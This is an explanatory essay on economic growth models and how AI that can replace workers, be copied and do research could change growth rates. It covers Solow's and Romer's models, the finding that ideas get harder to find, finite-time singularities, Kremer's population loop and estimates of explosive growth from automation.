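# Economic growth when AI can reproduce and improve itself: the growth models and their assumptions

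## What holds growth down in the standard models

Growth theory studies why output per person rises over time and what sets the pace. Its standard models describe a whole economy with a few equations for what people and machines produce together, how the stock of machines changes, and how technology improves. Economists now use these equations to ask what artificial intelligence (AI) would do to growth if it could do most or all human work, be copied like any other equipment, and carry out the research that improves it. Their answers differ widely. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) of Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, think that AI able to broadly substitute for human workers could plausibly make growth about ten times faster, though they warn against high confidence. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones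 (2026) considers an acceleration distinctly possible but expects the work that machines still cannot do to slow it.

Income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, which doubles income every 35 years and raises it nearly twentyfold over the whole period. The rate stayed near 2% even as electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet arrived. Jones suggests in a 2026 talk that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing. A theory of growth has to explain both why income keeps rising and why the rate does not climb.

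### Capital and diminishing returns

In 1956 the American economist Robert Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, set out the model from which most later work starts. At its centre is a production function, a formula that gives output from the quantities of inputs. The version in commonest use is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and equipment), L is labour, and A is the level of technology. The exponent α is between 0 and 1, and 1% more capital raises output by about α percent. In competitive markets, α is also the share of income that goes to the owners of capital.

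The two exponents add up to one, so doubling capital and labour together doubles output. The usual defence of this assumption is replication, the idea that building a second identical factory and hiring a second identical crew should double output. Solow points out that the assumption also implies land is not scarce.

Doubling capital alone raises output by much less. If α = 0.4 and an economy has 100 units of capital and 100 units of output, doubling its capital with the same workers multiplies output by 2^0.4 = 1.32, to 132. With 400 units of capital, output is 174, and with 800 it is 230. Each doubling adds the same 32%, but needs twice as many new machines as the one before. An extra unit of capital yields 0.32 units of output on average in the first doubling, 0.21 in the second and 0.14 in the third. Economists call this diminishing returns. The yield falls because there are fewer people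 to work each machine, not because the machines are worse.

Solow then lets the economy save a constant fraction s of its output and turn it into capital, while the workforce grows at a rate n. Write k for capital per worker and y for output per worker. Then

dk/dt = s·y − n·k

The first term is new capital per worker. The second is the capital needed to give new workers as much equipment as existing workers have. Solow measures output after the replacement of worn-out machines, so depreciation does not appear. As k rises, y rises by less and less while n·k rises in proportion, so the two terms eventually become equal and k stops changing. With A constant at 1, output per worker settles at (s/n)^(α/(1−α)). At α = 0.4 the exponent is two thirds, so a country that permanently doubles its saving rate eventually raises output per worker by 59%, after which output per worker stops growing.

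This result comes from a difference between the two inputs. Erdil and Besiroglu call an input *accumulable* when reinvested output can raise its stock. Capital is accumulable because a richer economy can build more machines, but human labour is not, because in Solow's model the workforce grows at the rate n whatever the economy produces. In a footnote, Solow uses this point to explain why his results differ from an earlier theorem about economies in which every good helps to make every other good: "Here capital cannot be used to produce labor." He also tries a version in which higher wages draw more people into work, and in the Cobb-Douglas case output still ends up growing at the rate n.

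### How easily one input replaces another

The severity of diminishing returns depends on how well machines can replace workers. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that firms use when the relative price of those inputs changes by 1%. Suppose farm wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of renting tractors. If farmers respond by using about 10% more tractors per labourer, the elasticity is one and labour's share of their costs does not change. If they use only 5% more, the elasticity is about one half and labour's share rises. If they use 20% more, it is about two and labour's share falls.

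Solow works through three production functions with different values of σ. In the first, production needs machines and workers in a fixed ratio, like vans and drivers, and σ is zero. The second is the Cobb-Douglas function, where σ = 1. The third is Y = (a√K + √L)², where σ = 2 and a is a constant. If capital and labour start out equal, with α = 0.5 and a = 1, and capital is then multiplied by 100 while the workforce stays the same, output does not change in the fixed-ratio case, rises tenfold in the Cobb-Douglas case and rises about thirtyfold in the third. In the third function, capital can produce output without any workers, and each extra machine adds at least a² units of output. Solow finds that if s·a² is greater than n, capital and output per head grow without end, even with no technical progress.

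When the elasticity is below one, labour limits how much output can grow as machines are added. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights on the two inputs, even an infinite quantity of machines can only double output from that starting point. The elasticity can also describe substitution between the tasks that make up a job or an industry, and when it is below one, every task is essential. In the Cobb-Douglas case, where the elasticity is exactly one, output has no ceiling as capital grows, but the return on capital falls towards zero.

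### Total factor productivity

Since capital alone leaves income per worker flat in the long run, the 2% has to come from A. Economists call A *total factor productivity* (TFP), meaning output per unit of all inputs combined. They cannot observe it directly, so they estimate its growth as the part of output growth that capital and labor do not explain. Suppose output and capital both grow by 3% a year and the workforce by 1%. With α = 0.4, capital and labor account for 0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 1% = 1.8%, and the remaining 1.2% is growth in TFP.

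Output per worker in this example grows by 2%, faster than TFP, because better technology raises output, the economy saves part of the increase as new capital, and that capital raises output again. In the long run, output per worker grows at g/(1−α), where g is the growth rate of A. Here that is 1.2%/0.6 = 2%. Part of the effect of technology therefore appears in the statistics as investment.

Because TFP is a residual, it also reflects things that have little to do with inventions. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) notes that TFP in Italy and Spain fell for two decades, although neither country can have lost ideas. He attributes the fall to misallocation, meaning that capital and workers were in the wrong firms. A larger gap in Solow's account is that the modeller chooses the growth rate of A, so the model reproduces steady 2% growth in output per person by assuming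 steady 1.2% growth in A.

### Ideas that everyone can use at once

Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) explains the growth of A within the model. It starts from the fact that ideas are nonrival, which means any number of people can use the same idea at once, while ordinary goods are rival. A million workers need a million computers, but a spreadsheet program has to be invented only once for all of them to run it.

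In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering on the design of a 20-megabyte hard disk, then builds a factory, hires 100 workers and produces 100,000 disks a year. To double its storage output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but not a second design. If 20,000 hours of engineering would have produced a 30-megabyte disk that the same factory could make, a firm that doubled everything, including design hours, would get three times the storage. Production therefore has constant returns to the rival inputs and increasing returns to rival inputs and ideas together. The Cobb-Douglas function has the same property, since doubling K and L doubles output, and doubling A as well quadruples it.

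This makes it hard to pay for the ideas. If the firm sold its drives at the cost of making one more, the revenue would cover the factory and the workers but not the design. In Romer's model, inventors therefore hold patents that let them charge more than that cost, which makes research worth funding.

For the pace of invention he used a very simple equation. With R for the number of researchers (he measures them by their education) and δ for a constant,

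dA/dt = δ·R·A

Each researcher adds new ideas in strict proportion to the existing stock, A, so the stock grows at a rate of δ·R. A constant number of researchers is then enough for constant growth forever, and doubling their number permanently doubles the growth rate. Proportionality in A allows unbounded growth, so Romer writes that unbounded growth "is more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose proportionality partly for convenience and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that opportunities for research were diminishing.

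### Ideas that get harder to find

The evidence soon went against that choice. Jones (1995) argued in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* that the link from the number of researchers to the growth rate conflicts with the record of the industrial economies. Later figures also conflict with it. Research employment in the United States grew by 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1% a year from then to 2018, nearly tripling overall. Romer's equation implies that growth should have nearly tripled too, but TFP growth was flat or falling. The US figures alone are an imperfect test because Americans also use ideas from abroad, but research employment across the rich countries of the OECD grew even faster.

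Jones kept Romer's account of ideas and changed the equation for producing them. In the notation of his 2021 survey it reads

dA/dt = R^λ A^(1−β)

If the parameter λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the flow of new ideas, because some of them pursue the same discovery. The parameter β is the rate at which progress gets harder as technology advances. The equation is Romer's when β = 0 and λ = 1. When β is between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries still help researchers, but too little to keep percentage growth constant without more researchers. When β is above 1, even the absolute improvement a given research team makes in a year shrinks as technology advances. Estimates of β range from about 0.2 for computer chips to 6 or 7 for corn and soybean yields, with about 3 for the United States economy as a whole.

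The long-run growth rate follows in two steps. Divide both sides by A, so that the left side is the growth rate of technology:

g = R^λ / A^β

For g to stay constant, the top and the bottom of the fraction have to grow at the same rate. If the research workforce grows at the rate n, the top grows at λn, and the bottom grows at βg. Setting λn = βg gives

g = λn/β

Take λ = 1 and β = 3. Doubling the level of technology at an unchanged growth rate then takes 2³ = 8 times as many researchers. If the research workforce grows by 3% a year, technology grows by 1% a year. If it grows by 1%, in line with a population that grows by 1%, technology grows by a third of a percent. (In Jones's survey A is in units that make income per person grow at the same rate as technology. With A as in the Cobb-Douglas formula above, income grows faster by the factor 1/(1−α).)

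### A limit on the level and a limit on the growth rate

Without technical progress, Solow's model limits the *level* of output, because income per worker approaches a fixed value. The formula λn/β limits the *growth rate*, and income can still rise forever under that limit. The table applies Jones's equation to an economy where technology currently grows by 1% a year, again with λ = 1 and β = 3, and varies only the growth rate of the research workforce.

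| Yearly change in number of researchers | Growth rate of technology after 100 years | Level of technology after 100 years (today = 1) | Eventual course |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3% | 1% | 2.7 | grows by 1% a year for ever |
| +1% | 0.44% | 1.8 | growth rate falls towards 0.33% |
| 0 | 0.25% | 1.6 | growth rate falls towards zero, level rises without limit |
| −1% | 0.13% | 1.4 | level never passes 1.6 |

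The level of technology has a ceiling only if the research workforce shrinks. If the workforce stays constant, technology's growth rate falls towards zero, but its level keeps rising without limit.

The same distinction explains how growth can be 2% when the formula gives much less. A one-off rise in the number of researchers, or in saving or schooling, has a *level effect*. It raises growth while the economy adjusts and leaves income higher, but growth then returns to λn/β. The adjustment can be slow. Jones calculates that if technology is growing by 2% a year and its long-run rate is 1%, half the gap closes in 14 years when β = 3 and in about 200 years when β = 0.2.

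Jones attributes 0.5 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in American income per person since the 1950s to longer schooling and 0.2 to a larger share of the population in work. The other 1.3 points are TFP growth, of which he attributes 0.3 to better use of people's talents, 0.7 to the rising share of workers who do research, and 0.3 to growth of the workforce itself. Only the contribution from workforce growth can continue indefinitely, because schooling cannot lengthen forever and the share of workers doing research cannot exceed 100%. Long-run growth would therefore be about 0.3% a year.

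He calls the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and its weakest part is the split between research share and workforce growth. The split depends on λ/β = 1/3. He assumes this value because the data provide only one number, the growth that came from ideas, which isn't enough to determine two unknowns. A ratio of one half would raise the long-run figure to 0.5%, still a quarter of the historical rate.

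Adding researchers could also postpone the slowdown. Fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people work full-time in research, and Jones thinks the number could rise three- or even sevenfold as China, India and other countries develop. With a ratio of one third, that would eventually multiply income by 1.4 or 1.9, which is a large gain but again a level effect.

Better researchers might in principle substitute for more researchers. Some growth models, following Robert Lucas, let skills compound from one generation to the next, so that the quality of researchers grows exponentially while their number stays constant. Jones objects that this works only if children whose parents have twice the skill learn twice as much from each hour of study, and he finds essentially no evidence for that. Each additional year of schooling raises a worker's productivity by roughly 5 to 7%, and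 people can spend only a limited number of years in school.

The remaining source of growth is the number of people, which does not respond to saving or investment in these models, and the outlook for population growth is poor. Women in high-income countries had 1.7 children on average in 2015–2020, and a stable population needs slightly more than two. Growth in the standard models is therefore slow because higher output cannot buy more labour and ideas get harder to find. If ideas did not get harder to find, β would be zero, and a constant number of researchers would sustain constant growth, as in Romer's model. If output could buy researchers as it buys machines, n would rise and fall with investment instead of depending on births.

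## Exponential growth, accelerating growth and infinite growth in finite time

If output could buy researchers, a richer economy would do more research, which would make it richer still. This feedback alone does not determine how fast growth would rise or whether it would ever stop rising. Writers on AI use "explosion" and "singularity" for several growth paths that growth theorists distinguish.

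The mildest effect AI could have is a level effect, which raises output without permanently raising its growth rate, as a higher saving rate does in Solow's model. A bigger change would be a permanently higher growth rate. *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek's survey of the models, gives the example of the Industrial Revolution, which raised global growth from near zero to over 2% a year. In both cases growth ends up exponential, with output doubling at regular intervals.

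*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of growth that keeps accelerating. In a *Type I* growth explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In a *Type II* explosion, output becomes infinite at a definite date, which is called a finite-time singularity. The table shows four economies that start with an output of 1 and would otherwise have kept growing at 2% a year.

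| Path | Output after 50 years | After 90 years | After 99 years | Growth rate in year 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level effect: output jumps by half, growth stays at 2% | 4.1 | 9.1 | 11 | 2% |
| Higher constant growth of 4% | 7.4 | 37 | 52 | 4% |
| Type I: the growth rate itself rises by 2% a year | 5.6 | 156 | 514 | 14% |
| Type II: infinite output in year 100 | 4.0 | 100 | 10,000 | 200% |

After 50 years the Type II economy is the poorest of the four and is growing at only 4%. Decades of data would not be enough to tell these paths apart.

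Aghion and colleagues derive both explosions from automation. If machines do all the work of making goods, output is A × K. Ignoring wear and tear, an economy that saves a fraction s of its output then grows at g + s·A, where g is the growth rate of technology. With s = 0.2, A = 0.25 and technology improving by 1% a year, growth is 6% at first and 11% after 70 years. This is a Type I explosion, because technology improves at a fixed rate regardless of output. If machines instead do all the research, more machines speed up technology, better technology raises output, and higher output allows more investment in machines. The growth rate then rises with the size of the economy, and the explosion is Type II if earlier discoveries help later ones enough.

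Futurists' forecasts of "the singularity" do not all refer to the same type of growth. Aghion and colleagues interpret Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea in 1993, as forecasting a Type II event, and Ray Kurzweil, who gives a date of about 2045, as forecasting the start of a Type I regime.

### The blow-up date

The simplest equation with a Type II explosion is

dy/dt = y^(1+ε)

where y is output, in units that make a further constant unnecessary. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, g = y^ε. The exponent ε is the percentage by which the growth rate rises when the economy becomes 1% larger. If ε is zero, growth is constant and output is exponential. If ε is negative, growth slows as the economy expands.

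If ε is positive, the growth rate itself grows at ε times g, so dg/dt = ε·g². It is easier to follow 1/g, which has the simple rate of change d(1/g)/dt = −ε. It falls by the same amount every year, so it must reach zero, and when 1/g is zero the growth rate is infinite. Starting from a growth rate g₀, this happens after

t* = 1/(ε·g₀)

If growth starts at 2% a year, 1/g starts at 50 years. With ε = 1, 1/g falls by one year each year and reaches zero after 50 years, when growth becomes infinite. With ε = 0.5, this takes 100 years, as in the Type II row of the table.

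Output becomes infinite at a finite date when its doubling times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. With ε = 1, output first doubles in 25 years, then in 12.5, then in 6.25, and the infinitely many doublings take 50 years in total. In the Type I row, the first three doublings take 26, 17 and 13 years, and later ones keep getting shorter, but too slowly for the total to be finite.

Most of the acceleration comes near the end. With ε = 0.5, growth reaches 4% after 50 years, 20% after 90 and 30% after 93.

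Forecasters often define explosive growth by a threshold rather than by the shape of the growth path. Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive when it is ten times what is typical in today's advanced economies. Specifically, they look for a year in which gross world product, the output of the whole world, exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. They compare with the earlier peak so that a rebound from a disaster doesn't count. At 30% a year, output doubles in 2.6 years.

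Growth can cross a threshold such as 30% a year without any lasting acceleration. A one-off tenfold rise in output over eight years means growth of 33% a year, followed by a return to ordinary growth. By contrast, a Type I explosion that starts slowly might take centuries to reach 30%.

### What a singularity means

Economists do not expect output to become infinite. David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), written at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), follows the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette in treating a singularity as a sign that a system is heading for a change of regime that the equations leave out. Roodman names three omissions. First, the equations use calculus, which represents invention as a stream of infinitely small steps that spread instantly, whereas real inventions take time to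 spread. If a simulation moves in steps of finite length, output becomes enormous but never infinite. Second, the equations fix the share of output that people invest, though people would surely change it as their circumstances changed. Third, they leave out the limited flow of energy from the sun and the earth's interior.

Roodman takes the singularity as evidence that self-reinforcing growth is unstable and could end in a boom or in a crash. When he adds a natural resource that production uses up, the simulated economy takes off, exhausts the resource and collapses.

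### More people, more ideas, more people

Steady growth of 2% is recent. Growth has accelerated over thousands of years, and the best-known explanation is a feedback loop between population and ideas. Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) models this loop with two assumptions. The first comes from Thomas Malthus: land is fixed, so more people mean less income for each, and population rises or falls until income returns to a constant, low level. Better technology therefore increases the population but doesn't raise income per person for long. The second is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population. Because everyone can use the same idea at once, twice as many people improve technology twice as fast.

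Together these make the growth rate of population proportional to population, which is the equation above with ε = 1. Kremer tested it on estimates of world population, which rise from 125,000 people in one million BC to 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 5.3 billion in 1990. Across 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more annual population growth, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero. If technology had advanced independently of population, the growth rate would have been unrelated to the size of the population.

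With 3.0 billion people in 1960, Kremer's coefficient implies growth of 1.6% a year, and the blow-up formula then gives an infinite population 63 years later, in 2023. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues made the same kind of extrapolation in 1960 and arrived at Friday, 13 November 2026, presumably as a joke.

The loop can accelerate growth even as ideas get harder to find. With β again for how quickly research gets harder, and λ = 1, population growth in Kremer's model varies with population raised to the power 1 − β × (land's share of output). If β = 1 and land earns a third of output, the power is two thirds and growth accelerates. At β = 3, the figure for the modern United States, the power is zero and the acceleration disappears. Kremer considers a third a generous share for land and also tries a tenth, which would raise the power at β = 3 to 0.7. The strength of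 the loop therefore depends a good deal on how much land limited production.

Kremer also compared regions that had no contact with one another. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from the Old World and from each other. Larger regions began with more people, so their technology should have advanced faster. In 1500 the Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and mainland Australia 0.026. Tasmania was about as sparsely populated as mainland Australia, but its people had no boomerangs, bone needles or means of making fire. The inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculates that if technology had nothing to do with initial population, there would be a 1 in 24 chance that the four inhabited regions' technology would rank in order of their size.

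This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from very few cases, and the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals. The model ranks the regions better than it predicts their densities. When fitted to the Old World, it predicts a density of 0.056 for the Americas, about a sixth of the estimated density.

### How falling birth rates cut the loop

In the fuller version of Kremer's model, the feedback between population and technology eventually brings itself to an end. Technology advances faster and faster, but population can grow only so fast, so income per person eventually starts to rise. Higher income at first means more surviving children, but at high incomes families have fewer children because parents' time is worth more and education costs more. Population growth therefore peaks and then declines, which demographers call the demographic transition.

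World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, soon after von Foerster's forecast, and has since fallen by half (Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*). Women worldwide had 5.0 children on average in the early 1950s and 2.5 in 2015–2020. Output still funds research, but it no longer raises the number of people who could do it. The growth rate of technology then falls back towards Jones's limit of λn/β.

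Roodman is not fully satisfied with population growth as the explanation of steady economic growth. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at much the same pace. Jones attributes this to the rise in schooling and in the share of workers who do research.

### Fitting a curve to 12,000 years

Roodman applied the accelerating equation to output instead of population. His series for gross world product begins in 10,000 BC at $1.6 billion (4 million people at a subsistence income of $400 a year, in 1990 dollars) and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. He added random shocks to the equation, so that a plague or a lucky invention can shift the later path, and estimated the parameters that make the actual history most likely.

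His estimate of ε is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. When the projection starts from output in 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The probability that the explosion never comes is about 1 in 10^69. This assumes that the equation is right and will stay right, so it is no guide to how confident anyone should be.

By 2019, world output was growing much more slowly than the fitted curve implies. Under the blow-up formula with ε = 0.55, output becomes infinite 28 years after 2019 only if growth in 2019 was about 6.5% a year. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7% a year. With 3.7% growth and the same ε, the formula gives a date around 2070. This is a rough check because it ignores the random shocks, but it agrees with Roodman's own tests. Growth since 1960 has been slower than the fitted model implies,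 while output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of what the model would have projected from earlier data.

Other versions of the fit do worse. Fitting the equation to population alone gives a median date of 2175 for reaching infinity, because the population series includes the fall in birth rates. When Roodman fits the equation to income per person, the typical simulated history reaches infinity before 6600 BC.

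One reason to take the curve seriously is theoretical. Roodman shows that when output can buy more of every input, including people and technology, steady growth is almost impossible, and the economy tends either to decay or to accelerate. In his worked example, constant output is unstable unless β is above 10, and a comparable estimate for the United States is 4.

### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

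The same history can also be modelled as a series of steps in the growth rate. The economist Robin Hanson (2000) modelled two million years of world output as a sum of exponentials, each with its own constant growth rate. A small component that grows fast can have little effect on total growth for a long time if a large one grows slowly. Suppose one part of the economy has a size of 1,000 and doubles every 1,000 years, and another has a size of 1 and doubles every 15 years. Total growth is 0.07% a year at first, 2.3% after 150 years and 4.6% after 300, where it stays.

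In Hanson's account, farming and industry took over in this way. According to Roodman's summary, Hanson projected a next mode in which output doubles in a matter of days. A finite number of modes never produces infinite output, and there is no curve to extend to a date. The next jump is a guess, and it may not come. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu calls it an open question whether the Industrial Revolution was a new mode or a continuation of the older acceleration.

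Critics of the smooth curve argue that the early figures are too weak to settle whether growth accelerated smoothly. Erdil and Besiroglu, who think the population loop explains history well, accept that the point is open to reasonable debate and cite the researcher Ben Garfinkel as a skeptic. For world population, Roodman uses a margin of error of 25% in 1700, 75% in AD 1 and 100% in 10,000 BC.

Several data sets agree, but they are not independent. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, traces how they draw on one another. The economic historian Angus Maddison relied heavily on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's population atlas for dates before 1500, and Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 1900 come from the same atlas. Brad DeLong (1998) built his estimates of world output on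 Kremer's population series, and Hanson used DeLong's output series with different population figures before 10,000 BC.

Estimates of early output are even less reliable. DeLong found that income and population growth moved together from the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, and used that relation to infer income back to one million BC from population growth. Roodman fills the gaps between Maddison's dates by assuming that income moved with population. In both series, acceleration in early output therefore largely reflects acceleration in population. Between AD 1 and 1000, income per person falls slightly in Maddison's estimates, from $467 to $453, but rises in DeLong's, from $404 to $494.

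Kremer's own table is hard to reconcile with the smooth curve. Population rose about thirtyfold between 4000 BC and AD 800, from 7 million to 220 million, so on that curve its growth rate should also have risen about thirtyfold. But the rate was 0.07% a year in the millennium after 4000 BC and 0.09% in the two centuries after AD 800, and it was never above 0.14% in between. On these figures, growth in the farming era looks more like one of Hanson's constant modes, and the clear acceleration comes later.

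Kremer replies that random errors in the population estimates should hide the link between larger populations and faster growth, because an estimate that is too low makes the growth that follows look too fast. He adds that McEvedy and Jones pictured population as levelling off after each burst of invention, so they are unlikely to have built a smooth acceleration into their figures. He also notes that over periods long enough to average out wars and plagues, growth rose from 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1 to 0.073% between AD 1 and 1600. This last reply is better evidence that growth accelerated than that the growth rate was proportional to population. The rate roughly doubled, while population was never below 170 million in the later period and had reached only 50 million by 1000 BC in the earlier one.

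McEvedy and Jones, whom Roodman quotes, acknowledge that they occasionally guessed at their numbers. Roodman gives the oldest observations a third of the weight of modern ones. He also shifts the whole series by its margins of error, which moves the median date only to 2050 when he shifts it down and to 2043 when he shifts it up. The date is therefore not very sensitive to the level of ancient output. However, the test does not address the critics' main point, because with so few early observations, a gradual rise and a few jumps can fit the data about equally well.

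### What AI would change

Both readings of history leave room for faster growth, and the argument about AI does not depend on choosing between them. Besiroglu describes the old loop as one in which more output led to more people, more people to more ideas, and more ideas to more output. The demographic transition broke the link from output to people. If AI systems could do what human workers and researchers do, output could be spent on computing hardware, which could run more AI workers, who could produce more ideas. Biology limited the speed of the human loop, since world population never grew by much more than 2% a year, but hardware has no such limit.

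Whether restoring the loop would accelerate growth, and by how much, depends on how fully machines can replace people and on whether research effort grows faster than ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu say they would still find the basic argument persuasive if the population loop turned out to be the wrong account of the past, because the argument depends on labour becoming something that investment can produce.

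## Machines that can replace workers and be copied

The simplest model in which investment can produce labour leaves out research. Firms build machines that do the work of people, as they would any other equipment, and the machines do not improve over time. How much faster the economy would grow depends on how much of the work machines can do and how much they cost to build.

### Automation as a larger exponent on capital

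In Solow's model, a machine makes a worker more productive. Joseph Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998) models inventions that reduce the labour a firm needs but increase the capital it needs. In the model, only highly productive countries adopt these inventions, which widens the gap between them and the rest. Nakamura and Zeira (2018) explain in *Automation and Unemployment* that where wages are low, firms don't adopt the machines because hiring people costs less.

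Aghion and colleagues reduce the model to a few lines. Output is the product of many tasks, each raised to a power that reflects its importance, and the powers add up to one. A unit of a task takes one unit of labour or, once someone has automated it, one unit of capital. If firms divide labour and capital among the tasks as profitably as they can, total output is, apart from a constant,

Y = A K^f L^(1−f)

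where f is the share of tasks automated, with each task weighted by its importance. This is the Cobb-Douglas function again, but the exponent on capital now measures how far automation has gone.

Solow's formula for the long-run growth of output per worker, g/(1−α), becomes g/(1−f). If technology, A, grows by 1.2% a year, output per worker grows by 2% a year when f is 0.4, by 4% when f is 0.7 and by 12% when f is 0.9. Automation raises growth because the machines built with extra output then add more to output themselves.

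Neither growth nor capital's share of income climbed for most of the twentieth century, though by this formula both should have, because automation has gone on since the Industrial Revolution. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggest that people invent new tasks about as fast as machines take over old ones, which would keep f roughly constant. Trammell and Korinek agree that new tasks have partly offset automation so far, but they point out that people have a finite set of abilities. A machine that matched all those abilities could do the new tasks too.

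### When machines do every task

If f reaches one, labour drops out of the formula. Writing B for the level of technology, which stays constant for now,

Y = B K

B is the output that one unit of capital produces in a year. Because machines need no people, the millionth adds as much as the first, and diminishing returns to capital vanish. If the economy saves a fraction s of its output and a fraction δ of its capital wears out each year, capital and output both grow at

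s·B − δ

Unlike in Solow's model, a higher saving rate now raises growth permanently. If B = 0.4 and δ = 5%, an economy that saves 20% of its output grows by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 3% a year, and one that saves 50% grows by 15%. If B doubles to 0.8, the two growth rates become 11% and 35%.

Full automation is therefore not enough for explosive growth. With B at 0.4 and an ordinary saving rate, the economy would grow by only 3% a year, though it could keep doing so without new technology, unlike the economy in Solow's model. The United States now produces about $29 trillion a year with about $70 trillion of capital, a ratio of 0.4, but it also uses 165 million workers. Machines alone would produce less per dollar of capital unless a machine that replaces a worker is cheap.

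Erdil and Besiroglu estimate what such a machine might cost. They take the human brain to perform about 3 × 10^22 operations a year, a rough figure from Joseph Carlsmith. A dollar's worth of AI hardware performs about 2 × 10^18 operations a year, so hardware that matched a brain would cost about $15,000. They put AI workers at this price into a Cobb-Douglas economy where labour's exponent is 0.7 and investment can buy both AI workers and ordinary capital. Output then grows by more than 30% a year if the saving rate is at least 20%. In terms of Y = BK, B is about 1.5.

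The result is sensitive to the cost of an AI worker. By their formula, the economy would have to save 46% of its output to grow by 30% if each AI worker cost $50,000, and all of its output if each cost $150,000. The $15,000 figure also assumes software as efficient as the brain, and it covers computing and electricity but not a robot body.

This economy can arise even if machines never improve. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, a robot that can do any worker's job always costs the same to build. Firms don't build it while wages are low, but ordinary growth raises wages until the robot is cheaper than a worker. This happens once capital per worker has grown enough that (1−α)/α times that amount exceeds the robot's cost, where α is the exponent on ordinary equipment. The United States has about $420,000 of capital per worker, so with α = 0.4 a robot that lasted as long as other equipment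 would be worth building if it cost less than about $640,000.

If B does rise over time, the result is a Type I explosion. With B starting at 0.4 and improving by 2% a year, a 20% saving rate and 5% annual depreciation, growth rises from 5% to 29% over 70 years. Trammell and Korinek think firms would have good reason to raise B, because once machines can do without workers, firms profit from improving machines rather than from making scarce labour more productive.

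### Hanson's tenfold acceleration

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) gives an early estimate of the size of the effect. In its model, production uses labour, ordinary computers and other capital, with exponents of 0.25, 0.02 and 0.5. At first only people supply the labour. Computer prices halve every two years, and once an intelligent machine costs less to use than a worker, investors build as many machines as the economy can employ.

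World output grows by 4.3% a year before the change and by 45% a year after it, which doubles output every 18 months. If people keep a fifth of the work, perhaps because customers like being served by a person, output doubles every 27 months. Hanson's growth formula shows where the acceleration comes from:

growth = (g + h·n + c·p) / (1 − k − c)

General technology improves at g = 1% a year, population grows at n = 1.5% and computer prices fall at p = 35%. The exponents are h for work that only people do, c for work that computers do and k = 0.5 for other capital. Machine intelligence moves 0.25 from h to c. This raises the numerator from 2.1% to 10.4%, mostly because falling computer prices now make nearly all labour cheaper, and lowers the denominator from 0.48 to 0.23.

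If computer prices did not fall, the same formula would give growth of 2.9% before the change and 4.3% after it. The tenfold acceleration therefore depends mainly on machines getting cheaper. Copying them contributes much less, partly because Hanson chose cautious assumptions. In his model, doubling every input raises output by only 71%, so adding machines brings diminishing returns that the Y = BK economy does not have.

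Trammell and Korinek find an acceleration of similar size in a model where doubling all inputs doubles output, but one input, land, is fixed and earns 5% of income. Full automation raises capital's share of income, α, from 33% to 95%, so the multiplier on technical progress, 1/(1−α), rises from 1.5 to 20. If technology improves by 1.2% a year, annual growth rises from 1.8% to 24%. They conclude that under almost any standard assumptions, automating production alone would raise growth radically. Their survey, revised in September 2025, reviews the theory and does not estimate how likely such automation is.

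### Machines that replace workers imperfectly

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one, machines can also sustain growth without doing everything people do. The output added by an extra machine then never falls below a positive minimum, as in Solow's example with an elasticity of two, so the economy eventually behaves much like Y = BK. Trammell and Korinek judge that the elasticity is at most one today, so AI would have to change how production works for machines to sustain growth this way.

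The table shows how much the results depend on this number. In each row, capital and labour start out equal and each earn half of all income. Capital then grows 10,000-fold while the workforce and technology stay the same.

| Elasticity between capital and labour | Output rises by a factor of | Wage rises by a factor of | Labour's share of income at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | almost 100% |
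| 1 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 2 | 2,550 | 50 | 1% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5,000 | 1 | 0.01% |

The wage rises most when the elasticity is one, but an economy with that elasticity would never accumulate so much capital without better technology, because the return on capital falls to a hundredth of its starting value. When the elasticity is two, the return falls only by half, so investment can continue.

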